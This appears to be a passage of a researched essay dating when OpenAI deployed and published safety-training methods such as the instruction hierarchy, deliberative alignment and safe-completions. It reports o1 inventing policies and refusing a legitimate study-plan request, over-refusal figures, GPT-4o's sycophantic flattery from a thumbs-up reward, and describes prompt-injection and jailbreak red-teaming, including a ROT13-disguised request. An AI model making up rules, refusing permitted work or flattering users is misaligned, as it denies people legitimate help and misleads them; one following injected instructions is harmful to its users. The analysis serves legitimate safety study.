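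Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid three problems with training on such conflicts. A model may fail because the task is hard, a language model acting as judge may grade wrongly, and the model in training may learn to refuse everything. They therefore used very simple tasks that a short Python script can check, such as including the word "kiwi" or answering in valid JSON (a standard data format). They also included tasks that look forbidden but aren't, such as one where the system message gives a password and labels it as not confidential, and counted refusals of these tasks as failures.

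The attacks change as training goes on. An attacker model with no safety training writes a lower-ranked message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on whether the script passes the answer, up to a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then responds to the final message and receives a reward if its answer passes.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* contrasts the scripts with the 2024 version, which relied on language models as judges. The contrast is broadly right, although some of the 2024 tests only searched the answer for a fixed phrase or password.

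Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, on the dataset and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to people who could revise their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
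| Chat answers preferred to o1's | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Unsafe behaviour also fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy, although the training tasks had not included requests for dangerous content. Guo and colleagues call the losses, which were in everyday chat, slight regressions, while OpenAI's post puts the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions".

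The most demanding test used 127 paid workers, who shared a bounty, usually $510, for breaking a given model on a given type of task. They succeeded on 36% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini and 12% against GPT-5 Mini-R, despite more attempts against the latter. An attacker model trained against GPT-5 Mini-R also kept improving as it trained, so the defence is far from complete.

Another experiment shows how easily this kind of training can make a model refuse needlessly. When Guo and colleagues removed the tasks that penalise such refusals, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

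### Whether a released model uses IH-Challenge

Neither Guo and colleagues nor OpenAI names a released model trained on the IH-Challenge dataset. OpenAI calls GPT-5 Mini-R an "internal model". *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes IH-Challenge as improving "large-scale models like GPT-5-mini", which could suggest that the GPT-5 Mini on sale had the training, but the experiment used that model as the baseline.

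Later documents don't confirm a deployment date for IH-Challenge, so the lag between its deployment and publication can't be calculated. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes reinforcement learning for reasoning in terms general enough to fit many kinds of training data. *GPT-Red* (2026), on an automated attacker that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in its models, reports that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests, but good scores don't show which training produced them.

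## Deliberative alignment: published after o1 and before the release of o3

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI used this ability in a new method of safety training called deliberative alignment. The full paper came out on December 20, after the release of the finished o1 and on the day OpenAI previewed the next model, o3. The paper therefore came after deployment if o1 counts as the deployment, but before it if o3 does.

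In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues trace many safety failures to two limits of earlier training. Models had to respond immediately, with a fixed amount of computing, no matter how delicate the request was. They also had to infer the safety rules from large sets of labelled examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the written rules to the model itself, whereas rule-based rewards give them only to the grader.

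### How the model learns the specification

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. It also needs prompts sorted by safety category and a safety specification for each category. The model receives a prompt, with the matching specification in its system message, and writes a chain of thought, which tends to discuss the specification, and an answer. A judge model that also has the specification scores each result, and OpenAI keeps the ones with high scores.

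Next, OpenAI deletes the specification from the examples and fine-tunes the model on what is left. The name for this technique is context distillation. In simplified notation, training minimises

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -E\big[\log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)\big], \quad \text{where } (z, y) \text{ comes from } G_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the specification, $z$ the chain of thought and $y$ the answer. $G_{\text{base}}$ is the helpful-only model that wrote the examples, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and the average is over the examples that passed the judge. $G_{\text{base}}$ had $s$ in its prompt when it wrote the examples, but $s$ does not appear in the loss, so $\pi_\theta$ has to learn what the policy contains to reproduce the reasoning about it. Eric Wallace, who is also an author of the deliberative alignment paper, and his colleagues had used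 a similar technique to train the instruction hierarchy.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers safety prompts without the specification, and the judge, which still has it, provides an additional reward. Guan and colleagues call this stage outcome-based, meaning that the reward depends on the answer and not on the reasoning. The first stage supervises the process, because the model imitates the reasoning as well as the answer. BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* compares the second stage to RLHF with an AI in place of the human labellers.

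A TechCrunch report, reposted by the blog vatrimogeek (2024), describes one of OpenAI's example requests, in which a user asks how to make a realistic disabled person's parking placard. In the first stage, this prompt would come with the policy on illicit behaviour attached. Without the policy, the helpful-only model might have explained the forgery, but with it, the model recognises the request as forgery and declines. The judge gives this response a high score. If another attempt recognised the forgery but still gave printing instructions, the judge would give it a low score and OpenAI would discard it. During fine-tuning, the model learns to produce both the reasoning and the refusal from the question alone. In reinforcement learning, it answers the question again, still without the policy, and earns more reward for answers that comply with the policy. The finished model cites OpenAI's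 policy in its chain of thought, identifies the request as one for help with forgery, apologises and refuses.

Checking the policy in the chain of thought can also help against disguised requests. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper, shows o1 handling a message in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The user asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site and adds an instruction to answer without printing the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, writes "Let's check the policy", and works out that the user is trying to trick it. It then refuses in one sentence.

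People write the specifications but none of the example answers, and Guan and colleagues reserve human expertise for evaluation. They argue that as models become more capable, fewer people will be qualified to label their answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". OpenAI says it differs from Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI, which uses its written principles only to generate training labels, so the trained model never learns their text.

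### What the experiments found

Guan and colleagues compared o1 with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main comparison uses two public tests. StrongREJECT combines harmful requests with known jailbreaks, and its score is close to a worst case because it counts only the 10% of jailbreaks that work best on each request. XSTest consists of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Both tests are needed because a model that refused everything would do very well on StrongREJECT but fail XSTest. The paper's main finding is that o1 advanced the Pareto frontier, the best available trade-off between the two.

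OpenAI's system cards for o1-preview and o1 give figures for related tests. In the table, "safe" means that an automated grader judged the answer free of content that violates OpenAI's policy.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder harmful requests: safe answers | 71.3% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat: safe answers | 94.5% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 98% |
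| Standard test: harmless requests answered | 91% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| XSTest: harmless requests answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 94% |
| Text with images: safe answers | 99% | – | – | 96% |
| Text with images: harmless requests answered | 48% | – | – | 96% |

The largest gain on harmful text requests was on the harder set, where GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer more than a quarter of the time. On requests with images, o1 was slightly less safe but refused needlessly far less often.

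None of these comparisons isolates the method's effect, because the o1 models differ from GPT-4o in much more than safety training, and a model that reasons well might apply almost any policy better. The ablations, which remove one part of the training to see what it contributed, are better evidence. Guan and colleagues found that supervising the reasoning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning then refined that reasoning. Because the two stages have different effects, a model could have gone through only one of them, which makes the method harder to date.

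Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, accepts that the method works for what he calls mundane safety, or getting the model to follow OpenAI's content policy. He points out that the jailbreaks in the tests were designed against models without this training, and expects new ones aimed at the chain of thought. He worries more about relying on the method for more capable systems, because the model's own reasoning and judgement supply the training signal, so a flaw present at the start could grow, and because learning a rulebook does not give a model the right goals. Guan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in the paper, warning that future models could develop goals their developers never intended.

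Outside researchers have since tested the general method, with less favourable results. Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, found that having models refer to explicit safety codes made them consistently less helpful but only sometimes less harmful. Simple rules combined with example cases worked better. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such reasoning models to their base models. These results concern the general method and don't show how well OpenAI's own specifications and much larger training runs work.

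A possible side effect of deliberative alignment is that a model working from its memory of the rules can misremember them, which may have happened with o1. For the o1 system card of December 2024, OpenAI had GPT-4o look for deception in about 100,000 chains of thought and answers. GPT-4o flagged 180 of them, and 91 of those involved a policy that o1 had made up. In one case, o1 refused to help a user with a study plan for an application to a Chinese university because it decided that helping would be academic cheating, although OpenAI has no rule against such help.

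### What OpenAI disclosed before the paper

OpenAI described the method on the day it released o1-preview, but did not name it. In the launch post, OpenAI (2024) wrote of "a new safety training approach" that uses the models' reasoning to make them follow its guidelines. It added that a model can apply safety rules more effectively if it can reason about them "in context". On one of OpenAI's hardest jailbreak tests, it reported, o1-preview scored 84 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 22. In the system card published the same day, OpenAI wrote one sentence on the subject, stating that the models can reason about its safety policies in context when a prompt may be unsafe.

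The most informative text was the research post *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, in which OpenAI described "teaching the model our safety rules and how to reason about them in context". This nearly summarizes the paper's first stage, but it omits the judge, the deletion of the specification and the extra reward, all of which a competitor would have needed to copy the method. The phrase "in context" is also ambiguous. In this field it often refers to text in the prompt, so a reader in September could have concluded that OpenAI simply pasted its rules into the conversation.

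Another passage in the research post seems to contradict deliberative alignment. OpenAI wrote that it might one day want to monitor chains of thought for signs that a model was manipulating users. For that to work, the model would need to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI "cannot train any policy compliance" onto the chain of thought. Yet the first stage of deliberative alignment trains the model on chains of thought that discuss policy. Perhaps OpenAI meant only that it would not reward or punish the reasoning during reinforcement learning, which would fit an outcome-based second stage. It may instead have been describing a plan for later models, or o1-preview may have learned the rules differently from how the paper describes.

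OpenAI released the finished o1 on December 5. The introduction to its system card, in the PDF dated the same day, repeats the September sentence about reasoning over safety policies word for word, and again doesn't name the method. OpenAI softened a neighbouring sentence to say that reasoning was "helping" the models act in line with its safety expectations, rather than "ensuring" that they did.

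OpenAI introduced the name "deliberative alignment" on December 20, with the paper and the post. It was the last day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of announcements that began with o1. The same day, OpenAI previewed o3 and invited safety researchers to apply for early access.

### The o1 system card changed after the paper

The introduction to the web version of the o1 system card says the models reason about safety policies "through deliberative alignment", a phrase missing from the same sentence in the PDF. The page's header reads "Updated: December 5, 2024", so anyone relying on this page would conclude that OpenAI had named the method 15 days before publishing the paper.

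The page itself shows that this is wrong, because it includes material from after December 5. The first entry in its reference list is the deliberative alignment paper, with the note "Accessed: 2024-12-21". One footnote mentions an improved o1 that OpenAI launched on December 17, and another dates an added section to December 19. The numbering is also evidence of the change, since the first reference in the PDF, a paper on measuring bias, is the second on the web page.

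OpenAI therefore made at least one change to the web page on December 21 or later, after the paper came out, and left the old date at the top. It was probably not trying to backdate anything, since a footnote marks the section added on December 19 as an addition and the new reference gives its access date. The added name, however, is not marked as an addition. The PDF is the better record of what OpenAI disclosed on December 5, and the web page is evidence of what OpenAI was willing to state about o1 after the paper.

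OpenAI later used the expanded sentence as standard wording. It repeated the sentence, citing the paper, in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini.

### Which release counts

The paper's date is secure. OpenAI's post carries the date December 20, and the system card's access date shows that the paper was available by the next day. Counting from each candidate release gives these lags:

| Model | Release | Lag |
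|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | +99 days |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | +15 days |
| o3-mini | January 31, 2025 | −42 days |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | −117 days |

The last two rows can't be used to measure the lag, because earlier models were already trained with deliberative alignment. OpenAI wrote in its post that it used the method "to align OpenAI's o-series models", and the paper's experiments are on o1. The o3 preview on December 20 doesn't count as a deployment, because only safety testers were offered access. The lag should therefore be measured from either the release of o1-preview in September or the release of o1 in December.

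OpenAI's statement about the o-series covers o1-preview by implication, because o1-preview and o1-mini were the first two models in that series, but neither the post nor the paper's abstract and introduction names it. According to the TechCrunch report on vatrimogeek, the only text that does name it, OpenAI said the method had helped make o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini some of its safest models yet.

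The revised system card gives another reason to think deliberative alignment was in use by September 12, when OpenAI released o1-mini to customers. In the introduction, which covers the safety work on o1 and o1-mini, OpenAI attributes the reasoning about policy in "our models" to deliberative alignment. If that sentence applies to both models, the method was in use on September 12 whether or not OpenAI had used it on o1-preview. The sentence is boilerplate, though, and OpenAI may not have chosen the wording carefully.

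The test results are consistent with the September date but don't prove it. o1-preview and o1-mini did about as well as o1 on the harder harmful requests, and all three did far better than GPT-4o. If OpenAI had first used deliberative alignment on the finished o1, one might expect o1 to do visibly better than o1-preview, but it didn't. However, OpenAI's deception monitor results had no category for made-up policies in the September card, and in December this was the largest category. o1 may therefore have had more training on the specifications than o1-preview, though this evidence is weak because OpenAI grouped the flagged cases differently each time.

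September 12 is the better-supported deployment date, which makes the lag +99 days. OpenAI's description from that day matches the method's defining step, teaching a model the rules and how to reason about them, and its later statements apply the name to the whole series. It is unknown whether o1-preview also went through the second stage, which used the judge's reward. If both stages are required, the deployment date is December 5 and the lag is +15 days, since o1 is the model that Guan and colleagues tested. With the September date, the lag to the first description is zero, as it was for rule-based rewards.

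Whichever date is used, OpenAI shipped the method before publishing it, and was still using it when the paper came out. On December 20, the paper described how OpenAI had trained o1, then its newest generally available reasoning model. The paper also applied to models that customers did not yet have, because OpenAI went on to use the method for o3. Someone who read it that day could have known more about o3's safety training than the first users of o1-preview knew about that model's. Safe-completions later changed what the judge scores in the second stage, and therefore the reward, but the paper already mentions "safe completion" as a third option beside compliance and refusal.

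## Safe-completions: published with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and published a paper on the safety training behind it. The method, safe-completions, reuses the first stage of deliberative alignment. Its second stage rewards the model for giving helpful answers within OpenAI's safety policy, rather than for correctly choosing whether to comply or refuse.

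### The same question asked in two ways

OpenAI illustrates the weakness of refusal training with two requests to o3, its previous reasoning model. Both ask for the battery, wiring and electric current needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first reads like an engineering problem, and o3 answered it with calculations and a parts list. The second opens by asking how to light the charge, and o3 refused it in one sentence. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, so o3 should have treated the requests the same way.

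OpenAI calls such requests dual-use, meaning that the user's intent is unclear and the answer could be used for good or harmful purposes. A model that assesses only the request has to infer the intent, and small changes in wording can change what it infers.

In response to the first request, GPT-5 declined to give the figures and explained why. It pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier or a circuit model without numbers. This answer is safer than o3's, but less useful to anyone with an innocent reason for asking. OpenAI does not show GPT-5's answer to the second request, so the example doesn't establish that GPT-5 treats the two alike. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a later benchmark, is built around comparisons of this kind, with each set containing a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of roughly the same task.

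### Three kinds of answer and one reward

OpenAI generates the training examples as it did for deliberative alignment, but with different instructions to the model that writes them. The earlier instructions told that model to decide whether to comply or refuse. For safe-completions, OpenAI trains the model to choose among three responses:

- **A direct answer**, when the request is harmless.
- **A safe-completion**, when the policy restricts the content without banning it outright. The model gives high-level guidance and leaves out operational detail.
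- **A refusal with redirection**, when the model can't safely meet even part of the request. It declines politely, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

In one training example, a user asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. Two reward models read the prompt and the final answer, but not the chain of thought, and each returns a score from 0 to 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline violations of low severity. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer does what the user asked (direct helpfulness) or if it supports the user's wider goals and well-being, for example with a well-explained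 refusal and good alternatives (indirect helpfulness). The reward is the product of the two:

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into cars with keyless entry. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview of common methods and how owners can protect a car | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

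Refusal training would have favoured one of the first two answers, depending on how it classified the request. Under safe-completions, the first scores almost zero because it is unsafe, the second scores almost zero because it is useless, and the partial answer scores much higher. If the user had asked how to open their own car when the key's battery dies, full instructions would have been safe and could have scored 0.9.

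Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores also meant that OpenAI didn't have to balance weights against the reward model's score, as it had to with rule-based rewards. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is.

The product penalises small violations less, so the model can trade some safety for helpfulness, although OpenAI describes the aim as maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". In the example, a more detailed overview with $h = 0.8$ and $s = 0.8$ would receive a reward of 0.64, more than the fully compliant answer's 0.6. An answer that partly violates the policy receives the higher reward whenever its safety score exceeds the compliant answer's helpfulness score divided by its own, here 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. How often this happens in training depends on how much the safety model lowers the score for small violations,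 and the paper gives no typical scores.

### What OpenAI kept and what it replaced

OpenAI also rewrote part of its safety policy. Under the old policy on illicit behaviour, the model refused prompts that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such requests. OpenAI considers this appropriate for early models that did not reason, such as GPT-4 in 2023. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model can now answer a question about the most effective tactics of car thieves with a broad overview of well-known methods.

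Under the new policy, the model should still refuse when a user states a clear intention to do harm, such as wanting to blow up a building, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

OpenAI's Model Spec shows a small trace of the change. In the April 11, 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that some categories of instruction require "refusal or extra caution". By the October 27 edition, OpenAI (2025) had changed this to "refusal or safe completion".

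| Part of the training | Deliberative alignment | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the examples | A reasoning model that has the specification in its prompt | The same |
| Filter | A judge model that has the specification | The same |
| Choice taught in fine-tuning | Comply or refuse | Answer, safe-completion, or refusal with redirection |
| Reward for safety prompts | Depends on whether the model correctly refused | Helpfulness times safety |
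| Policy on illicit behaviour | Refuse requests for advice or instructions | Withhold answers that meaningfully facilitate harm |

Safe-completions therefore superseded only part of deliberative alignment. After August 7, the December 2024 paper still correctly described how OpenAI's newest model learned the text of its safety policies, but not what the model's reward measured. OpenAI writes that safe-completion training "builds on top of" the earlier method and mainly changes the reinforcement learning stage.

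From the system cards alone, a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had dropped deliberative alignment. OpenAI named the method in the introduction to its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini. It didn't mention it in the introduction or training section of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where it called safe-completions its "latest approach to safety training".

The contrast in the table is also sharper than the record supports, since OpenAI had already mentioned safe completion as a third option in December 2024. The 2025 method made that option central and gave it its own reward.

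### Two comparisons, one of them controlled

OpenAI tested the method by comparing two pairs of models. It trained the first pair for a controlled comparison, using a setup like that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. These two models had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether the safety training used refusals or safe-completions. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5. Those two also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so only the controlled pair isolates the effect of the method.

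Both pairs answered about 9,000 anonymised safety-related prompts sampled from real ChatGPT use. About two-thirds concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest covered erotic content, hate and sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent, checked the answers against OpenAI's policy, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

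In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, which OpenAI attributes to violations of lower severity. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3 on all three kinds of prompt. Its safety was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 higher on malicious ones.

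The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts came from the model learning to write refusals that score higher, not from helping with malicious requests. On OpenAI's scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety education scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. The training reward measured something close to this.

Even in the controlled comparison, OpenAI did not test the new fine-tuning examples and the new reward separately. The paper also does not specify whether the refusal-trained model learned the old or the new policy on illicit behaviour. If it learned the old one, some of the difference comes from the rewritten policy.

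### Severity and the biology test

OpenAI had a reasoning model rate how harmful each unsafe answer was, from negligible to high, because a model that gives fewer unsafe answers could still be worse if those answers were more dangerous. The reasoning model was not shown the safety policy. In both pairs, the unsafe answers of the model trained with safe-completions tended to be less harmful, as one would expect from a reward that penalises violations by severity and trains the model to leave out operational detail.

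OpenAI ran a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Most dangerous questions in biology are dual-use, because a student and an attacker may ask the same thing. Some of the prompts only looked dangerous, so OpenAI could also check for needless refusals. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

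The difference between the production models was much larger. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high harm (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they don't show how often either model gave a dangerous answer. The two models also differ in many ways besides safety training. The controlled biology result supports a narrower conclusion, that the method made answers more helpful without making them less safe.

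### Human ratings and later tests

The ratings above all came from OpenAI's own models. As a check, OpenAI had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote each answer or seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Human judgement | Refusal-trained (controlled) | Safe-completions (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
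| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

(The helpfulness figures for each pair don't add up to 100% because of ties.)

The lead in helpfulness is almost the same in the two pairs, at 23 and 24 points. This suggests that safe-completion training, more than GPT-5's greater ability, explains why reviewers found its answers more helpful. The safety gains are modest overall, but the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

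The paper contains no results for GPT-5's fast chat model, although OpenAI used safe-completions for that model too. In the system card, OpenAI compares the chat model with GPT-4o on a difficult set of realistic conversations. The chat model did significantly better on illicit requests, an improvement OpenAI credits to safe-completions, but significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation violations to be of low severity. OpenAI does not explain in the card how it adapted a method built on a chain of thought to a model that answers quickly.

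Outside tests have found less of the intended behaviour. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tested models on requests that combine text and images, the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completion, but it averaged only 7.9%. The smallest version, GPT-5 Nano, reached 12.9% but was also the least stable when the inputs changed slightly. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research prompts, the later GPT-5.5 directly refused 87.2% of dual-use prompts and partly complied with 6.8%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini directly refused 27.2% and partly complied with 21.3%.

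High refusal rates are consistent with OpenAI still using safe-completions, because refusal with redirection is one of the three responses the method trains models to give, and a strict biology policy would make that response the right one more often. A model's behaviour is therefore poor evidence of which training it had. Someone who saw only GPT-5.5's answers to those prompts might well have guessed refusal training.

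### The dates

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), published that day, the company wrote that the model was starting to roll out to free users and most paying ones, with business and education customers to follow a week later. Goldman (2025) reported the launch for Fortune the same day in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*.

The paper has two versions. The PDF on OpenAI's server is dated August 7. A lightly revised version is dated August 11 and appeared on arXiv on August 12. The lag is 0 days based on the first version, or +4 or +5 days if only the later dates are used.

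Other documents support the date on the PDF, which doesn't by itself prove when the paper went online. The system card of August 7 gives the paper's title. The launch post links to "our safe completion paper", but the link alone would be weak evidence because OpenAI has since edited the post, which now directs readers to a newer model. The paper's reference list also includes a source accessed on August 6, which fits a text finished the day before the launch.

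Safe-completion training may have reached a few users slightly before August 7. In the system card, OpenAI reports figures from "early A/B tests" that compared GPT-5's chat model with GPT-4o on real traffic from free and paid users. Some customers had therefore probably received answers from a version of GPT-5 before that date. However, OpenAI doesn't say when the tests took place or whether that version had been through safe-completion training. An unannounced trial that users can't choose to join is also hard to call a release, so August 7 remains the best-supported date.

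OpenAI published the safe-completions paper on the day it released GPT-5, its newest flagship, which was trained with the method. No earlier public text describes the new reward, so the lag to the first description is also zero.

### What the paper disclosed about o3

The paper also gave information about o3, the model that GPT-5 replaced. OpenAI (2025) issued o3's system card on April 16, 2025. (Another copy on an OpenAI site is misdated March 1, 2024, more than a year before o3's release.) In the card's introduction, OpenAI named deliberative alignment but did not explain what o3's training had rewarded.

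That information came 113 days later. OpenAI wrote in the safe-completions paper that o3 "has been refusal-trained", and the GPT-5 system card calls it "a refusal-trained baseline". This is consistent with the April card because o3 had both deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the policy and how to reason about it, and refusal training, which teaches the model what to do with the result of that reasoning.

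The paper also revealed that OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour had been close to a yes-or-no test of the prompt, and gave an example of o3 failing because of it. In the accompanying post, OpenAI wrote that it had developed rule-based rewards for GPT-4, which supports the March 2023 deployment date for that method.

OpenAI published this criticism of refusal training on the day GPT-5 became the default in ChatGPT, replacing o3 and several other models. It published the new method promptly, but gave its fullest account of the old method's weaknesses only when it had a better one to offer. The label "refusal-trained" therefore calls for some care, because it comes from documents that present the replacement. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that ChatGPT had relied "primarily" on refusal-based training.

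## Methods used without a paper, and papers without confirmed use

A lag needs both a deployment date and a publication date. Rule-based rewards, the instruction hierarchy, deliberative alignment and safe-completions have both because OpenAI published them and also put them in products. If OpenAI ships a method and never writes a paper about it, the method has no publication date. If OpenAI writes a paper and never ships the method, it has no deployment date. The four methods are therefore a selected sample, all from one corner of this table:

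| | OpenAI published a paper | No known paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Used in a released model** | Rule-based rewards, the instruction hierarchy, deliberative alignment, safe-completions | A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down; new techniques in GPT-4.5 |
| **No confirmed use** | CriticGPT, confessions, IH-Challenge | Invisible from outside |

The lags of these four methods would be the same whether OpenAI had used only these four or had used twenty and published only these. The sample also leaves out the most secretive cases, the methods that OpenAI uses but never publishes, whose lags keep growing. Statisticians call such data censored, because an observer knows only that each lag is longer than the time since deployment. Censoring also affects published methods that OpenAI has not yet used in products, whose eventual lags become more negative every day.

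### The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI published its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, according to a thread on its developer forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The explanation's one sentence on the training signal states that OpenAI teaches its models to apply the Model Spec's principles partly by using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The company added that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

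OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. Willison, in a piece with the same title, wrote that he had found the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second post outlines OpenAI's general procedure, which is still supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

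The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI gave no formula, but a simple one with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is

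$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on user feedback. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer's total is $0.8 - 0.3w$ and the flattering answer's is $0.6 + 0.3w$, so training favours flattery once $w$ exceeds one third. The primary signal still prefers honesty at that point, but it no longer decides the outcome.

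The post leaves out most of what another company would need to copy the reward. OpenAI didn't disclose the weight, the number of ratings or what the primary signal measured. During reinforcement learning a model writes new answers that no user has rated, so OpenAI presumably trained another model to predict the ratings, but the post doesn't describe one. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

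The deployment date is also somewhat unclear. According to the May post, the April 24 update introduced the "additional reward signal", but in the April post OpenAI said it generally learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These could both be true if OpenAI had earlier used the ratings for something else, such as choosing training examples. OpenAI first mentioned the feedback publicly five days after the April 24 update and identified it as a separate reward eight days after the update.

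OpenAI disclosed the new reward because the update had failed. It wrote that it hadn't announced the change in advance because it had expected it to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had lacked detail. If users hadn't noticed the flattery, OpenAI might well have kept the new reward private. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training. These updates may not all have involved a new method, but they give some idea of how much post-training happens without a paper.

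That August, OpenAI again trained on user behaviour, this time for the router in ChatGPT that chooses which model answers a message. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that it continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. It also wrote that it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in GPT-5's post-training. OpenAI therefore first described the new reward on the day of release, but only in a sentence or two.

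### GPT-4.5's undescribed techniques

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, as a research preview on February 27, 2025. In the launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had developed new, scalable techniques for "training larger and more powerful models with data derived from smaller models". It said these techniques made GPT-4.5 easier to steer, better at nuance and more natural in conversation.

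OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), issued the same day, has almost the same sentence and calls them alignment techniques. Both documents also mention that OpenAI combined new supervision techniques with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF like those it had used for GPT-4o. The supervision techniques may be the alignment techniques under another name.

OpenAI revealed little else about how it used smaller models to train GPT-4.5. The smaller models could have written answers for GPT-4.5 to imitate, ranked its answers or supplied the data for a reward model, and each would be a different method. *The Batch*, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, called the techniques "unspecified" in *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

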